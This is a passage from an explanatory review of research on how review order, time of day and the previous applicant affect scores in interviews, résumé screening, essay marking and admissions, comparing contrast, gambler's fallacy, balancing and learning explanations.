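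Time of day can affect scores independently of review order. *This may be the best time of day to ace your job interview* (Callaway, 2025) describes research on Italian oral examinations, where students' chances of passing varied considerably with the hour. This could reflect the students' alertness as well as the examiners', and it would affect one examiner's first student and another's tenth alike if both sat at noon. To separate the effect of the hour from that of review order, a study needs evaluators who start at different times.

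In 1993, Michael Willihnganz and Lawrence Meyers used records of 818 job interviews at a utility company to test whether an interview's time or place in the schedule affected its ratings. Panels of three asked questions drawn from an analysis of the job and rated the replies against benchmark answers. Neither factor had an appreciable effect, according to a summary by Metaview, a firm that sells interview software. Without a margin of error, we can't tell whether there was no effect or 818 interviews were too few to show a small one. The study would certainly have missed a bias of the size found in Canvas.

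### Eight thousand interviews in Seoul

Kim and Park had ten times as many interviewees, who were also seen in random order. Their data cover all of the roughly 8,100 people a leading university in Seoul interviewed in 2018 for its two main admission tracks.

In the recommendation track, about 4,080 applicants each had two six-minute interviews in separate rooms. For the first, applicants received an article and four questions 24 minutes in advance, and the interviewers could ask only those questions. In the second, the interviewers asked their own questions about the applicant's school record. Another 4,022 applicants, in the record track, each had one ten-minute interview that combined both kinds of question. Groups had between 16 and 31 applicants in the recommendation track and between 8 and 23 in the record track.

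Two interviewers sat in each room and graded without conferring. Before the interviews, interviewers met to discuss suggested answers to the preset questions and how to grade other answers. Kim and Park converted the grades to a scale from 1 to 5, on which scores had a standard deviation of about one point. The table gives the range of their estimates across the abilities graded in each interview.

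| | Article interview | School-record interview | Combined interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset questions | All | None | Some |
| Change in score for each later place | −0.002 to −0.001 | +0.001 to +0.002 | +0.002 to +0.007 |
| Extra points for the last applicant | +0.16 to +0.22 | +0.09 to +0.13 | −0.02 to +0.06 |
| Change in score for each extra point the previous applicant received | +0.02 to +0.05 | +0.06 to +0.38 | −0.09 to +0.28 |
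| Margin of error for that change, either way | 0.03 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

Scores changed very little with each place in the order. The steepest slope, for analytical ability in the combined interview, gives the twenty-third applicant 0.15 points more than the first, or about 0.13 standard deviations. The gap could be nearly twice that within the margin of error, but most of the other slopes are smaller and point in no consistent direction. Coming first made no detectable difference. Kim and Park conclude that order had no practical importance, and their evidence strongly supports this for a steady drift in standards.

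The researchers also checked that the interviewers were not simply grading at random, which would hide any effect of order. In one typical comparison, the two interviewers gave the same grade 43% of the time, against the 25% expected by chance. The grades therefore contained information, but order could still have affected them, because both interviewers saw the same applicants in the same order and could have been biased in the same way.

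The flat average in Kim and Park's regressions is not evidence that the interviewers were calibrated before the session began, though the discussion of model answers may well have calibrated them. If interviewers gave cautious grades at the start, strong applicants would lose and weak ones would gain. With average grades near the middle of the scale, the two effects would largely cancel out, so regressions that estimate average scores would show almost no effect. A better test would be whether grades spread out as the session went on.

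The evidence for an effect is stronger for the last applicant. In the article interview, the last person in a group scored 0.22 points higher than expected on two of the three abilities, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and 0.16 points higher on the third. Gains this large would rarely occur by chance. However, the same interviewers gave all three grades within the same six minutes, so the three gains are not independent evidence. Last applicants also had smaller gains in the school-record interview, which had different interviewers, but none in the combined interview in the other track.

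Kim and Park's two reasons for considering these gains unimportant are unconvincing. First, they compare the last applicant with the first, so the slight decline over the session offsets most of the bonus. In their clearest example, the ability with the 0.22-point bonus, the thirty-first applicant scores only 0.07 points higher than the first. But the next-to-last applicant suffers the same decline without getting the bonus, and scores about 0.22 points lower than the last. Second, they express differences as a percentage of the average grade, but that percentage depends on how the university numbers its grades. If the scale ran from 101 to 105, the same bonus would seem about thirty times smaller, though it would move an applicant past just as many rivals.

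The university interviewed up to five applicants for each place in the recommendation track. As a rough estimate, if one in five were admitted on this score alone and scores followed a bell curve, a gain of a fifth of a standard deviation would raise an applicant's chance from 20% to about 26%. The real change must be smaller, because the university also considers documents and other grades. Only about one applicant in 26 was last in a group, so the bonus for being last could hardly affect the overall quality of admissions, but it could matter to the people who received it or who narrowly missed a place because somebody else did.

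Kim and Park cite research on figure skating to support their view that order effects are small. In those data, a skater who performed one place later finished about two percentile points higher. Kim and Park's simulation converts this to a slope of only 0.0017 on a five-point scale like theirs. The two figures are difficult to reconcile. Between the first and last of twenty skaters, the effect would be 38 percentile points by the first figure but only 0.03 points on the five-point scale by the second. The skating effect looks much larger than any order effect in Seoul, though contests have the other problems described above.

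### Why the previous applicant seemed not to matter

Kim and Park also tested whether one applicant's grade affected the next one's, and found no substantial effect. In the article interview, an extra point for the previous applicant was associated with a rise of 0.02 to 0.05 points for the next one, whereas a contrast effect would have produced a fall. In the German results, a yes for the previous grant candidate lowered the next one's chance of a yes by about 6 percentage points, which roughly corresponds to a coefficient of −0.06. All three estimates from the article interview are precise enough to rule out a coefficient that low.

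The estimates for the other two interviews are too imprecise to support any conclusion. They are compatible with no effect, with the German grant effect, with the German firm's effect of about −0.13, and with a strong effect in the opposite direction. Kim and Park call them negligible because they judge size by how much the first applicant's grade would affect the fourth's. Even a coefficient of 0.38 shrinks to 0.05 when cubed, but the next applicant would still gain 0.38 points for every extra point the previous applicant received.

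The interview about school records most resembles the German grant interviews, since the interviewers chose their own questions and had no model answers. But the Korean data provide the least evidence about carry-over in that interview.

Much of the imprecision comes from the method. For the school-record interview, Kim and Park use grades from at least seven interviews earlier as stand-ins for the latest one. If grades hardly depend on one another, these earlier grades predict the latest one poorly, and the estimate becomes very uncertain. The method also removes only an interviewer's constant generosity. If an interviewer is generous for half an hour and then strict for the next, neighbouring grades will resemble each other, which could hide some contrast even in the article interview.

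The Seoul data also include no independent measure of quality like the German third-party assessments. Both interviewers in each room saw applicants in the same order, and applicants moved from the first room to the second, so the interviewers in the second room probably saw them in much the same order too.

Longer sequences might explain part of the difference. In the German grant interviews, the previous candidate mattered much less towards the end of the twelve interviews, and many of the Korean interviews came even later in a session. But even the weaker link in the last three grant interviews, about −0.03, is outside the margins of error for the article interview.

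The most obvious difference is the interview itself. Six minutes on four preset questions leave little time to treat applicants differently, and interviewers can compare replies with agreed answers instead of with the previous applicant. Preset questions alone can't stop the previous applicant from affecting scores, though. The German consulting firm also used structured interviews, and the previous candidate mattered more there than in the grant programme. The firm's short sequences may explain the larger effect.

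Agreed answers are a more promising explanation. The interviewers in Seoul had them for the preset questions, and so did the panels at the utility company, where place in the schedule made no appreciable difference. But both also used more than one interviewer at a time, unlike the German organisations, and neither study varied one feature at a time. The Keele examiners became stricter during the session despite having detailed prompts, so a good scoring guide may protect applicants from comparison with their neighbours but not keep the standard steady all day.

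## Scoring written applications one after another

Selectors usually reject most applicants before any interview, often on the basis of a written file. Readers work through these files much faster than interviewers work through candidates. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) draws on four months with recruiters at a large European company. The recruiters usually had hundreds of applications per vacancy and aimed to spend one minute on each candidate, whereas a German grant interview lasted 35 minutes.

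It isn't clear whether reading faster makes the previous applicant matter more. A hurried reader has less time to check a file against the job's requirements and may compare it with the last one instead. But fast readers also get through long sequences, and in the German grant interviews the previous candidate's influence faded as the sequence went on. A recruiter reads twelve files in about twelve minutes, while twelve of those interviews took a whole weekend.

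Reviewers can reread a written application before changing its score, whereas interviewers can change a score but cannot repeat the conversation. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BiasEye*, interviewed seven experienced admissions reviewers and found that they often reopen files to revise earlier scores. This can be difficult because by then they may not remember why they gave the original score. At some universities, junior reviewers first remove the weaker applications so that senior reviewers can concentrate on the rest. The senior reviewers see a narrower range of quality, which should weaken contrast effects, but they never see applicants who were narrowly rejected in the first round.

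A written application, like a recorded interview, cannot react to the evaluator, so any effect of order on its score must come from the reader. For researchers, this is the most useful difference from a live interview.

### Answers from eighty job candidates

Applied, a hiring-software company spun out of the Behavioural Insights Team, tested how review order affected the scores given to answers from real job applications. Eighty people had answered four work-related questions when they applied for a post at the Team. About 150 reviewers from an online research platform each scored 100 of these answers from one to five stars, using a scoring guide and without seeing names. Reviewers scored a batch of answers to one question before moving on to the next, and each reviewer got a different random order. Every answer received about 50 scores, and their average served as the benchmark of its quality.

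Answers that a reviewer read first averaged 3.52 stars, compared with 3.35 overall. Assuming ratings typically vary by about one star, the margin of error is roughly 0.08 stars either way if the 3.52 average covers all four questions (about 600 ratings), and roughly 0.16 if it covers only one. The larger margin is nearly as big as the 0.17-star difference, but answers read first scored higher on every question, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

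The Team points out that 0.17 stars separated the top candidate from the twelfth, who was borderline for an interview, and that the same gap separated the twelfth from the twenty-ninth, whom the Team would have rejected. A candidate would gain that much only by being read first by every reviewer on every question. With three reviewers and four questions, being read first once adds about 0.014 stars to the candidate's average. A candidate could realistically get the full bonus only where everyone reads the files in the same order, for example by surname or date of arrival.

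Reviewers' scores were also further from the benchmark at the start. On the first question, the average gap shrank by about 17% from the first answer to the last. The Team describes this as growing accuracy, but it shows only that reviewers' scores moved closer to the average reviewer's.

These reviewers started out more generous and more erratic, which Unkelbach and Memmert's account of calibration would not suggest. On that account, reviewers avoid extreme scores at the start, so their early scores should be close to the benchmark, because averages of 50 scores tend to bunch near the middle of the scale. Tiredness doesn't explain the bonus well either, because the bonus returned with each new question, when reviewers had done more work than before. More likely, they had to work out afresh what a good answer to each question looked like, and gave the first answer the benefit of the doubt.

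To test for contrast, the Team took the ten best and ten worst answers to each question and looked at the scores that came next. An average answer scored lower after one of the best and higher after one of the worst. The boost after a poor answer was larger than the drop after a good one, and it extended to the second and third answers after it. This may be because the average score of 3.35 left more room on the scale below it than above, so the worst answers may have differed more from a typical answer than the best ones did.

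This is good evidence that contrast occurs when people read written answers, since the order was random and the answers were real. But the reviewers were not recruiters and would never work with the people they scored. The test also used only the top and bottom eighth of the answers, so it doesn't show how much a more ordinary neighbouring answer changes a score.

Applied also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a hiring platform that shuffles answers as the experiment did. The Team's account ends by recommending that design. Every reviewer in the experiment saw a shuffled order, so the results show that order affects scores but do not measure how much the product helps.

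### Forty invented résumés

In the 2016–17 academic year, Kessler and colleagues had 72 employers who recruited at the University of Pennsylvania each rate 40 invented résumés. The researchers chose the name, grades, work experience and other details at random for each résumé, so the quality of one was unrelated to the quality of the next. The employers knew that the candidates were hypothetical, but they had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used the ratings to match each employer with ten real students.

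Employers rated their interest in hiring each candidate from 1 to 10. The average rating was 4.7, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The table shows how much three features of a résumé changed its own rating and the rating of the next résumé. GPA is the American grade average, which here goes up to 4.0. The last column is the largest drop in the next résumé's rating within the margin of error, divided by the feature's effect on its own résumé's rating.

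| Feature | Change in the résumé's own rating | Change in the next résumé's rating | Largest contrast the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more point of GPA | +2.17 | +0.01 (± 0.24) | 11% |
| A prestigious internship | +0.91 | +0.05 (± 0.16) | 12% |
| A second internship | +0.45 | −0.05 (± 0.19) | 52% |

For GPA, the estimate is 0.008 with a standard error of 0.121, so the true coefficient is unlikely to be below −0.23, about 10% of the effect of the candidate's own GPA. The prestigious internship gives nearly the same limit. The second internship provides little evidence on its own, because it hardly affected the rating of the résumé that listed it. If all three features carry over in the same proportion, combining them lowers the limit to about 8% of a feature's own effect.

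The contrast effect was much stronger in the German interviews. In the grant interviews, the previous candidate's quality counted 17% as much as the candidate's own, even with the rest of the batch held constant, and the ratio at the consulting firm was about 50%. For the written applications, a ratio of 17% would mean a coefficient of −0.37 for the previous GPA, three standard errors from the estimate, and a ratio of 50% would mean −1.09, nine standard errors away. Noise in the German measure of quality doesn't explain the difference, since correcting for it did not make the previous candidate matter less.

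The length of the sequence might explain the difference between the résumé and German results. The résumé estimate averages over 39 pairs, most of which came later in the sequence than any in the German data. In the last three grant interviews, the link between neighbouring votes was about half as strong as on average. If the 17% shrank in the same way, it would fall to 8% or 9%, which is about the smallest effect the résumé data can rule out. If so, the employers may have compared neighbouring applicants at first and then settled on a fixed standard.

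The type of material could also matter, because an employer can check a GPA of 3.6 against a fixed requirement, while a written answer or a conversation needs interpretation. This could explain why Applied's reviewers showed contrast in batches of about 25 answers and the employers did not, although the difference could also arise because Applied looked only at extreme neighbours.

The null result does not rule out balancing. If an employer kept the average of all 40 ratings fixed, one strong résumé would lower each of the other ratings by only about a fortieth of its extra points. That effect is far too small to detect here, although a run of strong résumés could still lower the ratings of the rest.

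### Lower ratings after a white man

Ratings were 0.19 points lower after a résumé with a white man's name than after one with the name of a woman or a member of a minority, with a margin of error of about 0.17. The drop is 7% of a standard deviation, roughly the effect of a GPA one-tenth of a point lower. A white man's name two résumés earlier made no detectable difference if the résumé in between had the name of a woman or a member of a minority.

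Kessler and colleagues attribute this to implicit bias, a preference that people act on without intending to. They base this on which résumés the drop follows. They divided the résumés into a stronger 56% and a weaker 44%, using the ratings predicted from their qualifications. Among the stronger résumés, a white man's name raised the rating by 0.40 points and did not lower the next candidate's rating. Among the weaker ones, a white man's name did not raise the rating, but the next candidate scored 0.37 points lower. Employers hiring for science and engineering favoured white men directly and showed no spillover to the next candidate, while other employers showed the spillover but no direct preference.

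The three economists infer from this that employers are inclined to favour white men but need an excuse, such as a strong résumé. They infer that without one, employers mark down the next candidate instead, which makes the white man look better by comparison.

Each employer rated 40 people, so lowering the next candidate's score barely improves the white man's standing. The economists argue that an employer who deliberately wanted to help him would have marked down everyone else too, so the short-lived drop looks like an unconscious urge. But a short-lived drop would also fit explanations that don't involve favouring anyone. The penalty was about as large when the next candidate was also a white man, so it did not favour white men as a group.

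Kessler and colleagues also divided weak résumés from strong ones at the point where white men's direct advantage changed from negative to positive, so part of the difference in direct favouritism comes from the choice of line. The difference in spillover does not, but it is 0.38 points when they analyse the two groups separately and 0.22 when they use a single regression. The comparison between industries is weaker still, because only 30% of the employers were hiring for science and engineering. That implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points for that group, so its spillover could have been the same as that of the others.

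Ordinary contrast is a poor alternative explanation. For contrast to lower the next rating, the white man would have to seem unusually good, but ratings fell after weak white men, whom employers rated no higher than equally weak women and minority candidates. An earlier version of the study by Kessler and colleagues, from May 2022, used the term "contrast" for the result, but the August version dropped it.

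The effect could also have arisen because the other names raised the next rating, rather than because white men's names lowered it. Every résumé had a name that suggested a race and a gender, so there is no neutral case to compare with. The other names might, for instance, have reminded employers that they wanted a diverse intake. About 90% of employers said that they considered diversity, but those who gave it more weight did not show a larger effect, which counts against this explanation.

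There is a serious possibility that the overall effect is due to chance. It is 2.2 standard errors from zero, which chance alone would produce about once in 37 tests, and the economists tested several features of the previous résumé in data from an experiment with a different main purpose. They also checked whether the name on the following résumé was related to the current rating, which would have signalled a fault in the data, and it was not. The result still needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as an established form of discrimination. The evidence that the previous candidate's grades hardly mattered is firmer, because it doesn't depend on how the sample is divided.

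These figures come from the August 2022 working paper. In November 2023, Kessler, Low and Shan (2023) posted their replication data with a note that the article was forthcoming in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*. In March 2026, Kessler's page at the National Bureau of Economic Research still listed the article as conditionally accepted at the journal.

### Exam essays and admissions files

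Examination boards have far more data than employers do on scoring written work quickly. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) analysed the marking of 67,500 short English essays from a Chinese university entrance examination. Over five days, 88 trained raters produced 146,727 scores, or about 330 per rater per day. A computer distributed the essays at random, and at least two raters scored each one on a 20-point scale.

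For each score, Zhao and colleagues calculated what share of the rater's previous nine scores had been high, meaning 16 points or more. They controlled for the student's results in other parts of the test and the rater's general severity. Raters tended to give a higher score when more of their previous nine had been high, a pattern called assimilation. The tendency was weaker among more experienced raters.

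Earlier essay experiments had mostly found contrast, but their raters were untrained and read a mediocre essay after a run of very good or very bad ones. Zhao and colleagues cite a researcher who also found assimilation in a large standardised test, and who thought that professionals score semi-automatically, so each score drifts towards the last few. The effect in that test was smaller when more time passed between essays.

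A simpler explanation is that raters have generous and strict spells, which also limits what the interview data from Seoul can show. In the Chinese data, other raters scored the same essays. If their scores for the previous nine essays also predicted the rater's next score, the essays themselves would be influencing that score. The rater's own previous scores cannot show this, because a generous or strict spell would affect them as well as the next score.

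The evidence is weaker for real applications. In *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) studied 26,174 decisions by 117 academics who read applications to a graduate programme at a large American university. The academics rated each applicant from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a 2 or a 3 as a yes. The more applicants an academic had rejected since their last yes, the less likely the next applicant was to get a yes (correlation −0.25).

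Echterhoff and colleagues treat this as a sign that readers anchor on their recent decisions. But their example of the problem, a borderline applicant who gets in because the reader has just seen many weak ones, doesn't match their correlation. That effect would make a yes more likely after many rejections, and they found it was less likely.

Differences between readers could produce the whole correlation. Suppose one reader accepts 50% of applicants and another accepts 10%, and neither pays attention to order. The strict reader has longer runs of rejections and says yes less often than the generous one. If both make equally many decisions over a long sequence, pooling them gives a correlation of −0.22. The academics could also choose the order in which they read the files, so some may have read similar applications together. That choice cannot be the full explanation, though, because Echterhoff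 and colleagues found a correlation of −0.22 among online workers who judged product reviews in random order.

One other piece of evidence comes from a statistical model that predicted the admissions committee's final decisions from the files, without using the reading order. Readers disagreed with the model more often after long runs of rejections. Such runs may distort judgment, but the same pattern would appear if the readers with the longest runs were simply stricter than the committee. The data therefore don't show whether the previous file helps or harms an applicant.

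### When the reader stops early

The recruiters whom Alvarez and colleagues observed did not always read every application, although the studies above all assume that someone does. They chose how to sort the applications, for example by surname, and then either read all of them or stopped once they had enough suitable people. In the 2025 version of "The initial screening order problem", Alvarez and colleagues examine how that starting order affects who gets through.

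Alvarez and colleagues distinguish two tasks. In the best-*k* task, the reader scores every file and keeps the *k* highest. In the good-*k* task, the reader goes down the list and keeps the first *k* files that reach a minimum score. A perfectly consistent reader doing the best-*k* task picks the same people whatever order the files are in, apart from ties, but in the good-*k* task the selection still depends on the order.

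Suppose 120 people apply and half the files, including Vera's, are good enough. The recruiter needs six people for interview and stops reading after finding them. If the other files are in random order, the recruiter opens about twelve on average and leaves the rest unopened. Vera is certain of an interview if her file is among the first six. Her chance is about even in twelfth place and below 1% in twenty-fourth, whether she is barely good enough or the best of all 120. This effect is much larger than any effect on scores in the interview studies, and it occurs even if the recruiter judges every opened file correctly. If the recruiter sorts by surname, Vera will be in roughly the same part of the list for every vacancy.

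A quota changes which applicants lose out because of review order. In the main simulations by Alvarez and colleagues, three of the six places are reserved for a group that makes up a fifth of the applicants. If half the files in each group are good enough, the recruiter fills the three unreserved places after about seven files on average, but needs about 28 to fill the reserved ones. Even when the quota is met, two equally good applicants from the same group can have very different chances because of their positions in the list.

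How much the employer loses by stopping early depends on the pool and the order of applications. When outstanding applicants are rare and the minimum score is high, the good-*k* reader has to search most of the list and chooses nearly the same people as the best-*k* reader. When good applicants are common, the two readers choose different people but groups of similar total quality, so the employer loses little, but many applicants lose their chance of being chosen. If the list already puts stronger applicants nearer the top, even imperfectly, the good-*k* reader does almost as well as the best-*k* reader.

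Alvarez and colleagues run the simulations with an algorithmic screener, which by definition gives a file the same score anywhere in the list, and a human-like one, which tires. Real software may be less consistent. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) deals with language models that choose among several résumés in one prompt. Their choice may depend on a résumé's place in the list and the letter that labels it. The paper's method moves the matching résumé to different places while keeping the others in the same relative order, and also shuffles the labels. It treats the average over many orders as the model's true preference. Nobody could measure a human reader's preference this way, because people remember the files.

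As the human-like screener tires, its scores either become more erratic with each file or sink steadily. When scores become erratic and few applicants are outstanding, reading all 120 files and keeping the six highest scorers selects worse applicants than stopping at the first six who score above a moderate minimum. The errors are largest at the end of the list, so mediocre applicants there are the most likely to get greatly inflated scores.

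That conclusion depends on how fast the reader tires, which Alvarez and colleagues assumed and did not measure. In their simulation, the typical error by the last file is about four times the spread in the applicants' true quality. By contrast, the scores from Applied's reviewers came closer to the benchmark as they worked through the first question. They read only about 25 answers to each question, so a recruiter might still become erratic after a hundred files. A steady decline is more plausible over a short stretch, since the assumed rate per file is close to the drift in the Keele videos. But in the Canvas records, students whom teachers graded some thirty places later because of their surnames lost only about 0.6 points out of 100, which suggests that the decline does not continue in a straight line.

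## Which explanation fits the evidence

Evaluators who score Vera lower than she deserves just after seeing a strong applicant may be doing so for at least four reasons. They may be comparing her with applicants they remember (contrast). They may have expected a weak applicant next (the gambler's fallacy). They may want the day's scores to look normal. Or they may have reasonably concluded that this year's applicants are better than they thought and raised their standard.

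Under all four explanations, a yes is less likely after a yes, so autocorrelation alone cannot distinguish them. They differ in which earlier applicants affect a decision, and when.

| | Contrast with remembered applicants | Gambler's fallacy | Balancing a batch | Learning about the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the order of the earlier applicants matter? | Yes, the latest counts most | Yes, the latest counts most | No | No |
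| Does an earlier applicant matter more if they resemble this one? | Yes, if they do so more than the others | Only with separate expectations for each group | No | Only with separate standards for each group |
| Does strength in one skill mainly lower the next score for that skill? | Yes | Only with separate expectations for each skill | Only if evaluators balance each skill | Yes, if each skill has its own standard |
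| How does the latest applicant's influence change over the sequence? | Falls, then levels off | Stays about the same | Stays the same or grows | Keeps falling |
| Does long experience reduce the effect? | No, recent cases crowd out old ones | Possibly | No clear prediction | Yes |

### A model of remembered applicants

Radbruch and Schiprowski favour contrast as the explanation for the German interviews. They adapt a model of memory and attention that the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer published in 2020. In their version, a candidate of quality *q* receives the score

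*V* = *q* + *s*(*q* − *n*)

The norm, *n*, is an average of the quality of the candidates the evaluator has already seen. The number *s* sets how strongly the gap between the candidate's quality and the norm affects the score.

Some earlier candidates count more than others in the norm. Each has a similarity to the current case, which is higher the more recent the interview and the more the two candidates have in common. A candidate's weight is this similarity divided by the total for all earlier candidates, so the weights add up to one and one candidate can gain weight only if others lose it. This is associative recall, and memory researchers call the competition between memories interference. Radbruch and Schiprowski cite a study in which people's memory of where they had parked didn't get worse with time unless they had parked somewhere else in between.

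Suppose *s* is fixed at 0.2, and the last three candidates have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, starting with the most recent. Vera, who deserves a 6, follows two candidates who deserved a 5 and then one who deserved an 8. The norm is 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.8, so her score is 6 + 0.2 × (6 − 6.8) = 5.84. If the candidate just before her had deserved a 4 instead of an 8, the norm would be 4.4 and she would get 6.32. Reordering the original three candidates would also change her score. If the one who deserved an 8 had come first, the norm would be 5.6 and she would get 6.08.

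In the paper, *s* is zero when the candidate equals the norm and rises towards a ceiling as the ratio between them moves away from one. With Radbruch and Schiprowski's curve, *s* would be more than twice as large for a norm of 4.4 as for one of 6.8. If it were 0.2 in the case with the 8, it would be about 0.44 in the case with the 4, where Vera would get 6.7 instead of 6.32.

The two economists estimated the weights by finding the values that made simulated ratings most like the real ones. For the fourth candidate in a grant sequence, the third candidate has 72% of the weight, the second has 22% and the first has 6%. For the third candidate at the consulting firm, the second has 82% and the first has 18%. In an earlier version of the study, they used the grant estimates to simulate evaluators who all compared candidates with the same objective norm. About 15% of candidates would have received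 a different rating, and about 8% of evaluators would have put a different candidate first.

They also compared versions of the model by adding up the squared differences between simulated and actual patterns. A lower total means a better fit.

| Version of the model | Misfit, study grant | Misfit, consulting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Recent candidates weigh more | 129 | 15 |
| The same, but scores also move towards the norm | 167 | 16 |
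| All earlier candidates weigh the same | 325 | 61 |
| The norm is the average candidate, with no memory of individuals | 576 | 203 |

Giving recent candidates more weight clearly improves the fit. The second version, which allows assimilation, fits worse because it predicts small assimilation effects that do not appear in the data.

But the best version fits the firm better than the grant. The totals count each miss roughly in standard errors and cover 13 patterns for the grant and 12 for the firm, so a typical miss is about three standard errors for the grant and about one for the firm, which is as good as one could hope for. Radbruch and Schiprowski note that the model exaggerates the influence of some very large gaps in quality among grant candidates. The weights also depend on how the fit is measured. When every miss counts equally, whatever its standard error, the predecessor's weight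 rises to 88% for the grant and falls to 74% for the firm.

### Why a good fit does not exclude the gambler's fallacy

None of these versions includes an evaluator who commits the gambler's fallacy, and a simple one can produce the same scores as contrast. Suppose an evaluator thinks the average candidate deserves a 6. After candidates whose remembered average is *n*, she expects the next one to be as far below 6 as *n* was above it, so she expects 12 − *n*. Her score is 80% what she sees in the interview and 20% what she expected:

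*V* = 0.8*q* + 0.2(12 − *n*)

With a norm of 6.8, Vera gets 4.8 + 1.04 = 5.84. With a norm of 4.4, she gets 4.8 + 1.52 = 6.32. These are the same scores she received under contrast.

The two formulas do differ for candidates who deserve something other than a 6, because contrast spreads scores out and the fallacy pulls them together. This difference is little help in practice, since researchers do not know how spread out the scores would be without either effect. To tell the explanations apart, they need to look at which earlier candidates have the most influence and under what conditions.

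The gambler's fallacy also may not affect graded judgments. Xiang, Dorst and Gershman concluded in 2025 that, with truly random sequences, people show the fallacy when they predict one of two outcomes but not when they estimate probabilities. *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random* uses the same data to dispute this. If the original conclusion is right, the fallacy is a poor explanation for scores on a ten-point scale, because reviewers giving those scores estimate how good a candidate probably is rather than guess between good and bad.

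### Recency and resemblance

If memories fade only with time, a candidate seen an hour ago should have the same influence whether or not the evaluator has interviewed someone else since. If newer memories interfere with older ones, an interview in between should weaken that influence. Radbruch and Schiprowski tested this in the grant data by looking at candidates whose interviews had ended 45 to 90 minutes earlier. The vote on such a candidate was more strongly linked to the current vote when the evaluator had interviewed no one in between. Even immediate predecessors from more than 90 minutes earlier had more influence than candidates two places back from within 90 minutes.

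This supports interference, but the comparison uses interviews from different parts of the weekend. In the sample timetable, the third, sixth and eleventh interviews come 45 to 90 minutes after the one immediately before. Only the ninth comes 45 to 90 minutes after the interview two places before it. Earlier candidates have the most influence at the start, so the third interview may account for some of the difference.

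Contrast and the gambler's fallacy could both produce a weaker effect after long breaks, so this pattern does not help to choose between them. For the gambler's fallacy, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people expected fewer reversals from a coin that had been allowed to "rest" between tosses.

Resemblance between candidates provides a better test. The previous grant candidate affects the current score most when they resemble the current candidate more than the candidate two places back does. A reviewer prone to the gambler's fallacy could produce a similar pattern if she kept separate expectations for each group. After a strong physicist, for example, she would expect the next physicist to be weak but would have no expectation about the next medical student. The previous candidate should then matter much less when they belong to a different group from the current one, regardless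 of who was two places back.

The grant data do not show this. The previous candidate had about the same influence when both of the last two candidates resembled the current one as when neither did. It was weaker when the candidate two places back was the more similar of the two. Associative recall explains these results directly, because an earlier candidate's influence depends on how well they match the current one compared with the other people the evaluator could recall.

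This is the best evidence for contrast over the fallacy, but it is not overwhelming. The comparison between the most and least favourable cases is convincing, because chance alone would produce a difference that large only about three times in a thousand. The finer comparisons have p-values of around 0.04, and Radbruch and Schiprowski describe only their main estimates as preregistered. The firm's data had too few cases for the same test, since only 516 candidates came third in a sequence and followed a yes.

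### Separate scores for separate skills

If contrast comes from comparing people, a brilliant mathematician should lower evaluators' opinion of the next candidate's mathematics more than their opinion of that candidate's teamwork. Evaluators at the firm score cognitive skills, such as analysis and mathematics, separately from non-cognitive ones, such as leadership and teamwork. The table gives the regression coefficients linking each score to other evaluators' ratings of the previous candidate. A negative coefficient means a lower score after a better-rated candidate.

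| Previous candidate's rating | Coefficient for the next cognitive score | Coefficient for the next non-cognitive score |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | −0.096 | −0.035 |
| Non-cognitive | −0.035 | −0.065 |

Cognitive and non-cognitive skills each have more influence on their own score. Radbruch and Schiprowski treat both differences as support for contrast, but only the difference in the cognitive score is statistically significant (p = 0.025). The difference in the non-cognitive score could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The pattern would not arise if evaluators expected a reversal in overall quality, but it would if they expected a reversal in each skill.

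### Streaks and degrees of quality

Radbruch and Schiprowski also argue that under the gambler's fallacy, a yes should hurt the next candidate more when it follows another yes, because three in a row seems less likely than two. They did not find this in the grant interviews. A yes lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes by 6.5 percentage points when it followed a no, and by 4.7 points when it followed another yes. The difference is in the opposite direction from the prediction and could easily be due to chance.

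However, the version of the fallacy that Chen and colleagues use does not predict reinforcement either. Applied to an urn of six cases, half of them good, their model implies that a good latest case, instead of a bad one, lowers the expected chance of another good one by 15 percentage points, whether the case before it was good or bad. The model predicts that two yeses will do more harm than one and that the latest will do more harm than the one before, and both predictions fit the German estimates:

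| Last two decisions, earlier one first | Study grant, compared with two noes | Consulting firm, compared with two noes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | −7.6 points | −14.9 points |
| No, yes | −6.5 points | −10.8 points |
| Yes, no | −2.9 points | −7.6 points |

Contrast with remembered candidates predicts the same order, so the streak test does not favour either explanation.

Another test is whether the previous candidate's quality matters beyond the yes or no they received. With that decision held constant, a predecessor one standard deviation better lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes by 1.7 percentage points for the grant and 3.7 at the firm. This counts against the simplest version of the fallacy, in which evaluators just expect a no after a yes. As Radbruch and Schiprowski acknowledge, the result is compatible with a version in which evaluators expect a bigger reversal after a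 better candidate.

Contrast is the better explanation for the German interviews, mainly because of the evidence on relative similarity, but it may not be elsewhere. The reversals among Indian loan officers almost disappeared when officers were paid more for accuracy. The gambler's fallacy would predict this if the officers then studied each file more closely and relied less on their expectations. Contrast could also weaken with closer study, but the recall model does not predict that.

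### What recall leaves unexplained

The model underpredicts how much the effect fades in the grant interviews. The second candidate has only one predecessor, who therefore gets all the weight. With the estimated weights, the immediate predecessor's share falls to 77% for the third candidate, 72% for the fourth and about 70% from then on. The previous vote's influence should therefore be about a fifth weaker in the last three interviews than in the second and third. It was about 70% weaker, falling from 10 percentage points to 3.

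Something besides competition between memories must therefore reduce the effect. Evaluators may become surer of what each score should mean, which is the idea behind calibration. The recall model has the same problem with the résumé experiment. It would give the previous candidate most of the weight even in a sequence of forty, but that candidate's grades hardly mattered. Evaluators may be able to judge firm facts such as grades without comparing them with those of a remembered candidate.

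Radbruch and Schiprowski intend the recall model to describe the impression an evaluator forms during the interview, so it also does not account for the influence of later grant candidates. Balancing or learning could explain what happens when evaluators revise their scores at the end.

### Two conflicts with the MBA study

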